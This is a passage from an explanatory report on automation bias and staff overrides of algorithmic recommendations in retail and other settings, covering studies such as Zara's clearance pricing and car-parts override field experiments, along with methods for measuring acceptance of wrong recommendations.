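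Under the model, users become more complacent the more often a system is right. Suppose a chain improves its system so that only 2 recommendations in 100 are wrong, down from 10, and staff who used to catch 40% of the wrong ones now catch 10%. Staff still accept fewer wrong recommendations than before, 1.8 per hundred instead of 6. But if a faulty software update pushes the error rate back up to 10 in 100, they will accept 9 per hundred, more than the original 6, until they become more careful again.

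Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete with monitoring for a person's attention. They found both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not eliminate complacency.

Aviation Today reports a simulation in which nearly all the airline pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, even though they had been reminded before the flight that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the warning alone would not justify a shutdown.

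Medicine has produced most of the later evidence on experts. In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) reviewed 74 studies from healthcare and other fields and found that task experience, trust, workload and time pressure affected automation bias. They also noted that most research found better overall performance with clinical decision support, even though the systems introduced new errors. In a meta-analysis of clinical studies, wrong advice increased the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

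Experience helps, but it is unclear how much. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

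Other studies of experts are more reassuring. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. All four that found no evidence used experts doing tasks that resembled their own work. Of the other nine, five used online workers with no stake in the task, and the three that gave experts realistic tasks found much weaker effects. A shop manager knows the shelves and is affected by a bad order, which should make automation bias less likely. But the manager may have hundreds of order lines to approve before opening time, and few experiments reproduce that workload.

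### Working under time pressure

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied time pressure in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts judged the same images with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, a ten-second countdown ran for half the images. The AI was a working model rather than a simulation, and it did well on roughly half the images and poorly on the rest.

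The experts' estimates were closer to the truth with the AI than without it. To count harmful acceptances, the researchers used a cut-off of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for a common genetic test. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, an expert moved from the correct side of the cut-off to the wrong side in agreement with the AI. In 29, correct advice led an expert to move from the wrong side to the correct one.

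The 38 cases are about 7% of all 560 assisted estimates. The rate among wrong AI estimates alone must be higher, because the 560 include cases where the AI was right. However, some experts would probably have changed their minds after two weeks anyway, and no group repeated the task without the AI, so it is unclear how many.

Harmful acceptances were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 out of 280 each time. The final estimates in these cases were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it, but with only 19 cases on each side, this difference could be due to chance. There is better evidence that experts moved their estimates further towards the AI's under time pressure. Their average weight of advice, using a version of the measure limited to values between 0 and 1, rose from 0.48 to 0.54, which was statistically significant. This suggests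 that rushed shop staff might approve wrong orders no more often but make smaller corrections to the ones they do change.

A ten-second countdown only roughly imitates a busy shift, where the pressure comes from the queue. In *Algorithm Reliance*, Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2026) included a queue in their experiment. About 400 people took part, according to the University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?*. They recommended jokes to simulated customers, some with an algorithm that suggested which joke to offer. The researchers varied how fast customers arrived and how good the algorithm was.

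Participants followed the algorithm more when it was good and when the queue was busy. They served customers faster than people with no algorithm only when both were true. Participants in that group sped up further in later rounds as they increasingly accepted the algorithm's suggestion by default instead of weighing it against their own view. They received no explicit feedback on their results but learned how good the algorithm was by using it.

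Accepting by default was sensible in that experiment when the algorithm was the better one, since people who had it made better recommendations than people with no algorithm. People with the inferior algorithm did slightly worse than people with none. Accepting by default therefore becomes risky if an algorithm later gets worse, because someone who has stopped comparing its suggestions with their own judgment is unlikely to notice.

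### Which errors get through

Some errors are much easier to catch than others. Beck and colleagues planted four kinds of error. Workers caught 82% of figures with a spelling mistake, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong row or column of the table. But they caught only 31% of figures that broke a rule about which emissions count, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. The study had no group working without AI suggestions, so the 31% may reflect the difficulty of the rules more than automation bias.

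In ordering, a manager who knows the item might notice that swapped digits have turned 24 units into 42. An order based on last year's case size looks normal, so someone can catch the error only if they know that the supplier now ships in cases of 24 instead of 12. Two cases will then bring 48 units instead of the 24 intended.

Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026, including one that locked shoppers out of the checkout for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes Amazon's explanation that one incident involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI agent had taken from an old internal wiki. The Financial Times reported that an internal document had listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting. Amazon disputes that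 AI played a larger part.

By Amazon's own account, an engineer accepted wrong AI advice, and this harmed the website. The engineer was changing software rather than approving an order, and Amazon has not said what evidence the engineer could have checked. There is no way to tell whether automation bias led the engineer to accept the advice.

### Signs in the approval log

Approval time is the quickest sign to check. If a manager approves 180 order lines in six minutes, each line gets two seconds, which is hardly enough to read the stock figure and not enough to look at the shelf. An analyst can estimate the shortest time a real check would take and count the approvals that took less.

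Fast approval shows that nobody checked the recommendation, but not that it was wrong. It can be reasonable for cheap items that the system usually gets right. Slow approval doesn't guarantee a correct judgment either. Beck and colleagues found that workers spent almost the same time on wrong figures as on correct ones (54 and 55 seconds), and averaged 55 seconds whether or not they judged the figure correctly.

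Bulk acceptance is a clearer case, because one click on "approve all" cannot include a judgment about each line. The log should record whether staff approved each line individually or in a batch. If the share of batch approvals rises month after month, especially in the busiest stores, that would match the drift towards default acceptance in the queue experiment.

The clearest sign that staff are accepting wrong recommendations is an obvious data error that nobody corrected before ordering. For example, a store might order 240 units of an item that sells 20 a week. It might also order none of an item that usually sells daily but has sold nothing for five days while the system shows 15 in stock, which often means the shelf is empty.

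A chain can also work backwards from errors that it has already corrected:

1. List every correction to a stock count, case size or delivery record in the past three months.
2. For each one, find the recommendations that the system calculated from the wrong figure before the correction.
3. Recalculate them with the right figure, and keep those where the recommended order would have changed.
4. Count how many of these staff accepted.

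This method requires few resources and uses real errors, but it probably understates the problem because it includes only errors that somebody eventually found. To cover omission errors, the analyst should also include items that never appeared on an order list.

### Planting wrong recommendations

A planted-error test shows more directly where staff accept wrong recommendations. The software deliberately gives them a few, records which ones they accept, and restores the correct figures before anything reaches a supplier.

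The planted errors should resemble those the system really makes. The emissions workers caught many swapped digits, so a test made up of those would overstate how well staff catch errors. Staff must also have a way to discover each error, such as a stock figure that doesn't match the shelf. To test for omission errors, the software can hide a line that belongs on the order list, and testers can see whether anyone notices.

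Someone who changes every recommendation will catch every planted error, so catching them does not prove good judgment. The analyst also needs the override rate on similar recommendations that the software did not alter. In the ledger, staff overrode 40% of the recommendations with planted errors and 18% of the unaltered ones, a gap of 22 points.

To separate the effect of the recommendation from lack of knowledge, the software shows no recommendation for some randomly chosen items and asks staff for their own figure. If staff get 25% of these items wrong and accept 60% of the planted errors on similar items, about 35 percentage points of the failure rate come from seeing the wrong recommendation. The other 25 points would remain even if staff ignored the system, so checking recommendations more carefully would not remove them. In the flight experiment, the same subtraction, 41% minus 3%,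 gives 38 points for the effect of the recommendation.

#### How many are needed

If staff accept a share p of n planted errors, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If p is 60%, 100 planted errors give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, which is enough to tell a serious problem from a minor one. Halving that margin takes 400 planted errors.

The formula assumes that every planted error is an independent test, which is untrue if the same person sees several. Careless people tend to miss many and careful people few. The scores in the flight experiment varied about twice as much as they would have if all the students had been equally likely to follow a wrong instruction. This implies a correlation of roughly 0.2 between one person's responses. To allow for it, multiply the required number by

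1 + (m − 1) × 0.2

where m is the number of planted errors each person sees. The table shows the margins for an acceptance rate of 60%.

| Planted errors in total | Margin with one per person | Margin with ten per person |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±14 points | ±23 points |
| 100 | ±10 points | ±16 points |
| 200 | ±7 points | ±11 points |
| 400 | ±5 points | ±8 points |

It is therefore better to spread the planted errors across more managers. Testing 60 managers with two errors each, 120 in total, gives the 10-point margin. With ten errors per manager, the chain would need 280 errors to reach the same margin.

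A chain needs about 170 planted errors before a change and another 170 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in acceptance from 60% to 45%, even if each person sees only one. The method is too imprecise to judge individuals, because ten planted errors leave a margin of error of about 30 points around one manager's score.

The planted errors should also be rare. The aid in the flight experiment was wrong 12% of the time, the simulated mammography system was wrong in 30% of the later cases, and the emissions workers saw errors in four of the last seven tables. People who see mistakes that often may check more than they would at work. A chain that issues 1,000 recommendations a week could plant ten errors a week, which would raise its share of wrong recommendations from 10% to about 11%. After 12 weeks, it would have planted 120 errors.

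#### How to prevent harm

The main safeguard is that if a manager accepts a planted figure, the software automatically replaces it with the original recommendation before the supplier's deadline. If the manager changes the figure, the software reveals the test, shows the original recommendation and asks for a final quantity, so a manager who has noticed a real problem, such as a miscounted shelf, can still correct the order.

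The process for restoring the original figures must work before the test starts, so the first trial should use orders that cannot leave the system. Planted prices must never reach a shelf label or website, nor planted rosters the people on them. The test should exclude product recalls and legal rest periods, as with randomly withheld overrides, and it should also exclude medicines. The chain should keep planted figures out of the system's training data and give one named person the power to stop the test at once.

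Staff should know that tests take place but not when. Knowing this may make them more careful, which would make the measured acceptance rate lower than the everyday one. A secret test would avoid this problem, but staff who found out might stop trusting the system and start changing sound recommendations. Planted errors could have that effect even in an announced test, so the analyst should watch the override rate on normal recommendations throughout. In the emissions experiment, workers who saw three wrong figures at the start treated later figures much as workers who had seen three correct ones did. This is somewhat reassuring, but that task had only ten tables, whereas a store manager will work with the same system for years.

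## Finding out why staff change sound recommendations

The log records that a manager cut an order from 24 units to 12, but not why. The manager may have done so out of habit, because last month's order was badly wrong, or because a colleague in the next town did the same. Each cause needs a different remedy. For example, a better screen won't restore a manager's lost trust in the forecasts.

### Clearance prices at Zara

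Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (*Believing in Analytics*, 2023) traced the causes of overrides at the fashion chain Zara. Zara holds a clearance sale of 10 to 12 weeks at the end of each season, and one manager per country sets the prices, usually every week. The manager prices garments by category, such as all the basic tops that cost 19.95 euros during the season. Prices can only go down, and once two categories reach the same price they are priced together until the sale ends, so the manager has fewer prices to set.

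Before Zara had a pricing system, managers worked from a weekly report on sales and stock. For each category it gave the "rotation", which is how long the stock would last at the current rate of sale:

rotation = remaining stock / units sold per week

Managers usually cut a price when the rotation ran past the end of the sale, or when they wanted to merge two categories. They aimed to sell at least 90% of the stock.

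This rule of thumb can lose money. Suppose a country has 600 coats left, seven weeks to sell them, and sales of 50 a week at 30 euros. The rotation is 12 weeks, so the manager cuts the price to 20 euros, and sales rise to 70 a week. Over seven weeks the country sells 490 coats for 9,800 euros. At the old price it would have sold 350 coats for 10,500 euros. The cut clears more stock but earns 700 euros less, even if the leftover coats are worth nothing.

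Zara's new system forecast demand and searched for the prices that would bring in the most revenue. In a pilot in two countries in 2008, it raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Managers' bonuses grew with the revenue they generated, so Zara expected them to follow the recommendations without being told to. Managers in countries where Zara owned the stores had to use the system but could override it. Franchise managers could set prices however they liked.

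Managers overrode the system far more than Zara had expected. In the winter 2010 sale, adherence was 61.0% in the 34 countries with Zara's own stores and 46.4% in the 22 franchise countries. Managers often disagreed with the system about whether to cut a price at all. The median markdown was zero in the system's recommendations and 19.9% in the managers' decisions.

The researchers then estimated how overrides varied with the two concerns behind the old rule, clearing stock and having fewer prices to set.

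| | Own-store countries | Franchise countries |
|---|---|---|
| Share of recommendations overridden | 39.0% | 53.6% |
| Each extra week of stock: chance of an override | +0.9 points | +1.0 points |
| Each extra week of stock: average gap from the recommended price | +10.8% | +5.2% |
| Each extra price to set: chance of an override | +2.6 points | −1.5 points |
| Each extra price to set: average gap from the recommended price | +22.6% | No significant effect |

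Both groups of managers overrode more when stock would take longer to sell. When they had more prices to set, own-store managers overrode more, which fits the old habit of merging categories to save work, but franchise managers left more of the decisions to the system. People in the queue experiment by Snyder and colleagues also relied more on an algorithm when they were busy. A heavy workload can therefore raise or lower override rates. The Zara researchers suggest that own-store managers, who all worked at the company's headquarters in Spain, may have been keener to prove themselves because of comparison with their colleagues.

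These are correlations, although the researchers controlled for differences between countries, product groups and weeks. The system might have misjudged demand for the categories with a lot of unsold stock, which would give managers a good reason to override it. But managers seemed to be following the old rule when they overrode the system. They typically cut prices further than it recommended and ended up with one category fewer.

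### Two changes to Zara's screen

The new system's screen copied the old reports, so rotation was still prominent and revenue was not. In summer 2011 Zara added a revenue score, which is the revenue from the sale so far as a percentage of the initial stock's value at full price. If stock worth 100,000 euros at full price has brought in 45,000, the score is 45. Adding the score had no significant effect on adherence.

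A manager who sees a score of 45 cannot tell whether it is good. In summer 2012, Zara began showing managers their own score for the same product group and week of the previous year alongside the current one. A manager who sees 45 next to last year's 51 knows that revenue is behind. Franchise adherence then rose about 9.5 percentage points more than adherence in own-store countries, from a winter 2010 baseline of 46.4%.

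Zara made each change everywhere at once, so the researchers had no randomly chosen comparison group. They compared franchise managers with managers of Zara's own stores, who had asked for the changes and may have responded to them too. If they did, the true effect on franchises was larger than 9.5 points. The effect was smaller if franchise managers were already catching up for other reasons, but there was little sign of that after the first change. Because the first change failed, the second is also unlikely to have worked merely by reminding people that the system existed.

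The franchise managers who had followed the system least raised their adherence by 15.3 points, while those who had followed it most lowered theirs by 4.7. Some of that difference is probably due to chance, because unusually low or high figures tend to move back towards the average, but this can't explain why the average itself rose.

Average adherence stayed below 70% even after both changes. Revenue scores were higher in winter 2013 than in winter 2010, as expected from the pilot, but other things changed in those three years, and the study does not isolate how much of the gain came from higher adherence.

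### The same overrides with two explanations

Zara had evidence from a pilot that its system earned more, but it is less clear that the recommendations in other businesses are sound. In 2019, Liang Xu and two colleagues introduced order recommendations in about 20 stores of a Chinese convenience-store chain and left other stores unchanged. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment*, which appears to be an early summary of this experiment, describes managers who delayed orders the system recommended and rushed to place orders it did not. When they followed a recommendation to order, they tended to increase the quantity.

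The summary attributes this to behavioural biases and describes a "compliance trap". Managers departed from the recommendations most when the algorithm was accurate, and complied most when it was inaccurate and their judgment would have been most useful. A likely reason is that managers want help when demand is hard to predict and trust themselves when it looks easy to predict, which is also when an algorithm does well.

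Li, Wang and Xu (2025) interpret similar behaviour more favourably in their published study, *Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores*. Managers ordered popular items early or in larger quantities, and said in interviews that they were anticipating rises in demand that the system had not yet detected. Chong's *Digitally-assisted empowerment*, an article from Xu's university, gives examples such as ordering more drinks in a heatwave, or more snacks for corporate events near a store in a business district.

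The managers' explanation is plausible because the system used a simple moving average of past sales. Suppose a store sells 20 bottles of iced tea a week for three weeks and then 40 in the first hot week. The four-week average is 25, but if the heat lasts, a manager is right to inflate the recommendation to 40.

With slow-selling items, by contrast, managers postponed orders because they worried about being left with too much stock, much as Zara's managers did. That worry could be justified for some items and not others, but the log would not show the difference.

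Compared with managers who ordered without the system, managers who had it improved service levels by 2.9% without extra stock and spent 36.5% less time on ordering, about 45 minutes a day instead of 72. These figures don't show whether the overrides helped, because they don't include a comparison with what the system would have achieved if nobody had overridden it.

Some harmful overrides come from a habit of averaging the system's figure with one's own. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes three experiments on demand prediction in which people weighted the algorithm's figure and their own in the same proportion whether or not they had useful private information. Suppose the system recommends 24 units, the manager has 36 in mind, and the manager always orders the midpoint, which is 30. The order is 6 short if the manager has just found a miscounted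 shelf and 36 is right, but 6 too many if 36 was only a hunch and 24 is right. People in the experiments made better use of their own information once they knew which inputs the algorithm already took into account.

### Conflict with experience or with colleagues

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) used detailed driving records and surveys to study how drivers on a large Asian ride-hailing platform responded to a new system that recommended where to find their next passenger. Drivers were less likely to follow a recommendation that conflicted with their own experience of that place at that time, or with what other drivers were doing. They copied each other more when they were uncertain. Experienced drivers, and those who had seen good results from the recommendations, copied others less and were more willing to use the system.

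Personal experience can mislead because it is a small sample. Suppose a spot outside a station produces a passenger within ten minutes on 70% of evenings. About one in five drivers who try it three times will wait longer than that at least twice, and will probably remember it as a bad spot. Other drivers' choices can be even weaker evidence. If nine drivers head for the airport because a tenth did, their choices reflect only one driver's opinion.

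Drivers may also have a good reason to refuse. The platform designed its recommendations to make the whole network efficient, so it might send a driver to a district short of cars when that driver would earn more in the city centre. Proving that the forecast is accurate will not persuade a driver who objects to putting the network's efficiency ahead of their own earnings.

Others suspect that the company is misleading them. *On the Relocation Behaviour of Ride-sourcing Drivers* (2022) describes drivers who believed their platform withheld real-time information about busy areas to move them where it wanted them. A store manager could similarly suspect that head office recommends large orders to empty the warehouse. The remedy in both cases is to be open about the system's objective and, where that objective costs staff money, to change their incentives.

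### Distrust after a visible error

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments, with 2,367 participants in total, on how seeing an algorithm err affects people's willingness to use it. In three experiments, participants used business students' application files to predict how well the students had done. In the other two, they ranked American states by the number of departing airline passengers. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's, which were their own in four experiments and an earlier participant's in the other.

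Before choosing, some participants saw how the model's forecasts compared with the true results, some saw how a person's compared, some saw both, and some saw neither. The model was more accurate than people in every experiment. People's errors were 15–29% larger in the student task and 90–97% larger in the airline task.

Participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. Of the 741 participants who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model do better, and even they chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform. That difference was statistically significant in three of the four experiments that allowed the comparison.

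Participants judged the model more harshly than they judged people. In all four experiments that varied what participants saw, seeing the model's errors lowered their confidence in it, but seeing a person's larger errors lowered their confidence in that person in only one experiment. When participants were equally confident in both, most bet on the person.

Participants who earned money for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth were also more confident in their own ability, and less likely to choose the model, than those who had to be more precise. A manager whose orders count as successful whenever the shelf isn't empty has a similarly easy target and may become overconfident too.

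Unlike store managers, participants in the experiments had the same data as the model, so they had no private information to justify preferring their own forecasts. They also had to choose one forecaster for the whole paid round, whereas a store manager can accept the recommended bread order and change the milk order. People are less averse to an algorithm when they can adjust its output slightly, so the experiments may overstate how completely staff would abandon a system at work.

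#### Why other studies find a preference for algorithms

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, seem to have found the opposite. Across their experiments, participants made estimates about an image and forecast songs' popularity and romantic attraction, then received advice that some believed came from an algorithm and others from a person. They gave the advice more weight, measured by how far they moved their answers towards it, when they thought it came from an algorithm. Researchers asked to predict the result expected the reverse.

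Both findings can be true because the studies addressed different questions. Logg and colleagues point out that others have cited the 2015 paper as evidence of how often people use algorithms in general, although it is about the effect of seeing an algorithm err. The later work is consistent with the 2015 results for people who had not seen the model perform. In the 2015 paper's first experiment, these people rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5 and in themselves at 2.70. Among those who had seen only the model's results, the ratings were 2.49 and 2.60.

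People's willingness to rely on an algorithm also depends on whether the alternative is someone else's judgment or their own. Logg and colleagues found that participants preferred algorithms mainly when the alternative was another person's advice, and that the preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Similarly, more of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants bet on the model when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts than when it was their own, though this compares two separate experiments.

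Expertise also reduces the preference for algorithmic advice. Professionals who regularly made forecasts gave it less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. Store managers are more likely to be averse to a system's recommendations because they are used to forecasting, compare the recommendations with their own figures, and see the system's mistakes on the shelf. An employee in their first week might well trust the system more than they would trust a colleague.

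Algorithm aversion may not explain every override. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) found no sign of it when people evaluated answers to economic questions from human and algorithmic sources. Asking staff which kind of advice they prefer is also unlikely to reveal why they override recommendations. *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2023) found that people preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics, but their preferences did not predict whether or how they used the advice.

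### Too many false warnings

Many systems flag order lines that look faulty, such as one for ten times the usual quantity. A warning is a recommendation to stop and check, so dismissing it unread is a kind of override. Staff are likely to do this if most warnings turn out to be false, and even a good detector can produce mostly false warnings when faults are rare.

Suppose that 2% of order lines are faulty, and that the software flags 90% of the faulty lines and 5% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 lines:

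- 20 are faulty, and the software flags 18 of them.
- 980 are good, and the software flags 49 of them.

Staff see 67 warnings, of which 18 (about 27%) are right. Staff learn to dismiss warnings because the other 49 are wrong, and those wrong warnings may also prompt them to change sound orders without checking.

Catching more faults would barely raise the share of warnings that are right. Even if the software flagged all 20 faulty lines, only 20 of its 69 warnings (29%) would be right. Cleaner data would make each warning less likely to be right. If only 1% of lines were faulty, the share would fall to about 15%.

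Checking every warning can still be worthwhile. If a check costs 1 euro of staff time and each fault caught saves 20 euros, checking all 67 warnings and catching 18 faults gains 18 × 20 − 67 = 293 euros. Staff are then wrong to dismiss every warning because most are false, even if this feels reasonable after repeated false alarms.

A stricter setting might flag 70% of faulty lines and 1% of good ones. Staff would see about 24 warnings, 14 of them correct. Checking them all would gain about 256 euros, slightly less than checking all the original warnings, because the software misses six faults instead of two. But staff may be more willing to check warnings that are usually right. The stricter setting is better if staff check all of its warnings but would have checked fewer than about 87% of the original ones.

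Staff can also ignore warnings that they have no reason to doubt. The nearest field evidence comes from consumer finance. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* reports that many customers did nothing when an app warned them that their bank balance was about to fall below zero, and that simpler messages got a better response. A business that made its detector stricter because staff dismissed warnings would miss more faults without solving this problem.

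### Telling the causes apart

The analyst should first check whether the overrides were harmful, by pricing them as in the ledger and splitting the results by type of item, day and store. If overrides lose money on tinned food but make money on cold drinks in hot weather, staff probably know something about drinks that the system does not take into account. The analyst can then investigate why staff made the overrides that lose money.

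| Cause | Pattern in the log | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Attachment to an old rule | Final figures match those the old rule would have given | Show staff where the old rule loses money |
| Attention to the wrong measure | Overrides rise with a figure on the screen that is not the system's objective | Display the objective beside a reference point |
| Distrust after an error | Overrides jump in stores where staff saw the error | Explain and fix it, and compare the system's record with the staff's own |
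| Conflict with experience | Overrides follow the person's last few results with that item | Show results from many stores |
| Copying colleagues | Overrides spread among people who work together | Address the group, not one person at a time |
| False warnings | Staff dismiss more warnings after a run of false ones | Issue fewer and more accurate warnings |
| Incomplete system | Overrides make money in particular situations | Add the missing information or cost |

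Some matches will occur by chance. Suppose managers chose the old rule's quantity in 120 of 200 overrides. Orders come in whole cases, so there may have been only four plausible quantities each time, and picking among them at random would produce about 50 matches. The 120 matches are well above that, but 60 would have been little evidence that managers were following the old rule.

To measure how a visible error affects overrides, the analyst needs to compare the affected stores with stores that did not experience it. If the override rate rises from 20% to 32% in stores that received a badly wrong delivery, and from 20% to 22% elsewhere, the error probably caused about 10 points of the increase, and the other 2 would have happened anyway.

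It is hard to tell whether managers override a recommendation because of an old rule or a misleading measure, since the rule usually relies on the measure. At Zara, both influenced a manager who cut a price because the rotation was too long. Comparing new recruits with long-serving managers can help separate the two causes, because recruits have never used the old rule but see the same measure on screen. If recruits override as often when stock is high, the measure is the more likely cause, unless colleagues have taught them the rule.

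#### What to ask in interviews

The log doesn't record what someone knew, so the analyst also has to talk to staff. Showing a manager a few specific decisions from the past week and asking what they knew at the time that led them to change the figure works better than asking whether they trust the system, because stated preferences reveal little about use. The sample should include recommendations that the manager accepted. If the manager mentions the same local event when explaining both an accepted order and an override, the event doesn't explain the difference.

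Interviews should take place before the results are in, where possible, because a manager who knows that the iced tea sold out will find it easy to remember having expected it. Even then, people may give a sensible reason for something they did out of habit. The analyst should check the reason against other records:

1. Group the overrides by the reason that managers gave, such as "demand is about to rise".
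2. For each group, find similar recommendations that staff accepted in the same weeks.
3. Compare how far demand exceeded the system's forecast in each set, allowing for sales lost to empty shelves.

If demand exceeded the forecast by 15 units when managers overrode the recommendations and by 2 units when they accepted them, the managers anticipated demand that the forecast missed. If it exceeded the forecast by 2 units in both cases, they were probably inflating orders out of habit. The same test could help decide between the two accounts of the Chinese convenience stores.

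#### When staff are right

If the managers have good reasons for changing the recommendations, the system is incomplete, and pressing staff to follow it would make results worse. The system may lack information, or it may leave out a cost, such as the labor of unpacking deliveries, which the supermarket managers took into account.

Staff may be more willing to follow a system once it uses what they know. In *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, Kawaguchi ran a field experiment at a drinks vending machine business, where an algorithm advised workers on which products to stock. Workers were reluctant to follow the advice on average, but became more willing once the algorithm took their own sales forecasts into account. This could be because the advice improved or because workers trust advice they have contributed to.

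Once the analyst settles on a cause, the business can test it by applying the remedy in a random half of its stores. Detecting a fall in the override rate from 20% to 15% would take at least 900 recommendations in each half, and more if the same managers make many of the decisions. The analyst should count harmful and corrective overrides separately, because the remedy is working as intended only if harmful overrides fall more than corrective ones.

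## Deciding which recommendations staff may change

A business that measures how overrides affect profit will usually find that they raise it on some items and reduce it on others. It can then adjust its override protocol, which sets who may change which recommendations, by how much, for what reason and with whose approval. The best evidence on which recommendations staff should be allowed to change comes from two large field experiments in car-parts retailing. Overrides reduced profit in one experiment and raised it in the other.

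### Two car-parts experiments

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, studied a retailer whose software recommended which parts to remove from which stores. The retailer's merchants, who manage its product range, could override the software and keep a part on the shelf. For each of 4,397 parts, the retailer followed the software in a random 15% of the stores and the merchants in the other 85%. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

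Overrides raised profit on newer parts in their growth stage, when sales are still building up, but lowered it on mature and declining ones. The gain on a growth-stage part was roughly three times the loss on an older one, so overrides would have broken even overall with about a quarter of the parts in their growth stage. The growth-stage result is also more reliable, because it was clearly significant in every robustness check, while the average loss was often only marginally significant.

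In the second experiment, merchants at a spare-parts chain changed demand forecasts, which an inventory algorithm then used to make stocking decisions. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, found that these changes raised profitability by an average of 4.92% compared with leaving the forecasts alone. The gains were largest for high-margin items, items with little sales history and items from large suppliers. The researchers explain this by merchants' motivation, opportunity and ability. High margins make the effort worthwhile, the algorithm is more likely to be wrong when sales history is short, and merchants may know more about demand for large suppliers' products.

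| | 2020 experiment | 2025 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| What merchants changed | The decision to remove a part from a store | The forecast behind the decision |
| Items | 4,397 parts that the software wanted to remove | 17,476 parts from 96 suppliers |
| Alternative | The software's recommendation | The algorithm with an unchanged forecast |
| Effect of the changes on profitability | −5.77% | +4.92% |

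Merchants helped with newer parts in both experiments. But these parts cannot explain why the overall results differ, because they made up only 3% of the items in the 2025 experiment. The results differ for established parts. Merchants lost money on these in the 2020 experiment. In the 2025 experiment, they made money on those with high margins and had no clear effect on the rest, according to the web appendix to the 2025 paper.

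The choice of items may explain part of the difference. A part that the software recommends removing has probably sold poorly, and overriding that recommendation means continuing to pay to stock it. If the parts in the 2020 experiment resembled the low-margin parts in the 2025 one, overrides would have brought little benefit, although this alone would not produce a loss of 5.77%.

The rest may come from what the merchants changed. In 2020 their decisions replaced the software's recommendations, whereas in 2025 they changed the forecast, which the algorithm then weighed against the cost of holding stock. Neither experiment randomly assigned the same items to both kinds of change, so how much this mattered is unknown.

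### Changing an input or changing the decision

The order for 24 units in the replenishment example shows why the difference could matter. It included 6 units of safety stock, and the store already had 27 units on hand or on the way. Suppose the manager learns of a street festival and expects demand of 60. If they enter 60 as the forecast, the system calculates 60 + 6 − 27 = 39 and orders four cases of 12. If they work out the order themselves from the same forecast, they may forget to add the safety stock, subtract 27 from 60 to get 33, and order three cases. The store would then have 63 units to meet an expected demand of 60, with almost no safety stock.

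The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes eight laboratory experiments by Flicker (2025) on a method that corrects managers' forecasts for bias and calculates orders from them. The method consistently did better than managers who placed orders directly, and better than an algorithm that didn't use their forecasts.

Changing inputs is a sensible default for staff, but it may not be the better approach for language models. In the simulated inventory problems of Baek and colleagues, the combination of model and formula scored 0.538 when the model could change the formula's order, but only 0.501 when the model estimated demand and the other unknowns and the formula calculated the order.

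Staff sometimes know things that the system has no input for. The supermarket managers who moved deliveries away from busy days had no field for the cost of unpacking, so they had to change the order.

Changing inputs also carries risk, because an altered forecast may stay in the system for weeks and affect several stores, whereas an altered order affects one delivery. Each forecast change should therefore have an end date. Staff should also enter only figures they believe. A manager who raises the forecast to get more safety stock misleads everyone else who uses the forecast, including whoever plans the rosters.

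### Which recommendations staff choose to change

Another car-parts study suggests that staff who are free to change any recommendation choose poorly which ones to change. In FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*, Choi, Forker and colleagues examined one product category at a retailer that supplies nearly half a million parts but can fit only about 25,000 in an average store. A model recommended which parts each store should stock, and a few managers could override it.

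The managers overrode 48% of the recommendations. In 38% of all decisions, they made an override that they probably should not have made, and in about 10% they accepted a recommendation that they could possibly have improved. They made the right decision in 53%. The published figures are rounded, but they imply roughly these four outcomes:

| | Managers accepted | Managers overrode |
|---|---|---|
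| **Recommendation probably sound** | 43% | 38% |
| **Recommendation probably wrong** | 10% | 10% |

Accepting every recommendation would have been right about 81% of the time. About one override in five was corrective, so by the break-even rule these overrides helped overall only if a corrective one gained nearly four times as much as a harmful one lost.

The managers did add value where the model was weak, such as on new products and parts with volatile demand. But they did not override it much more often in those cases. The odds of an override were 10% higher for a brand-new product than for a five-year-old part, which would raise an override rate of 48% to only about 50%. The difference for volatile parts was even smaller.

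Some overrides had little to do with demand. The retailer supplied both its own stores and independent ones, whose owners were more careful with cash and saw the model's recommendations as a sales ploy. Managers overrode recommendations about equally often for both kinds of store, but 37% of the overrides for independent stores reduced what the store would stock, compared with 7% for company stores. Choi and colleagues found that giving in to the owners made decisions worse, because managers often left out products that would probably have sold. Restricting overrides by product would not solve this problem, because it comes from incentives.

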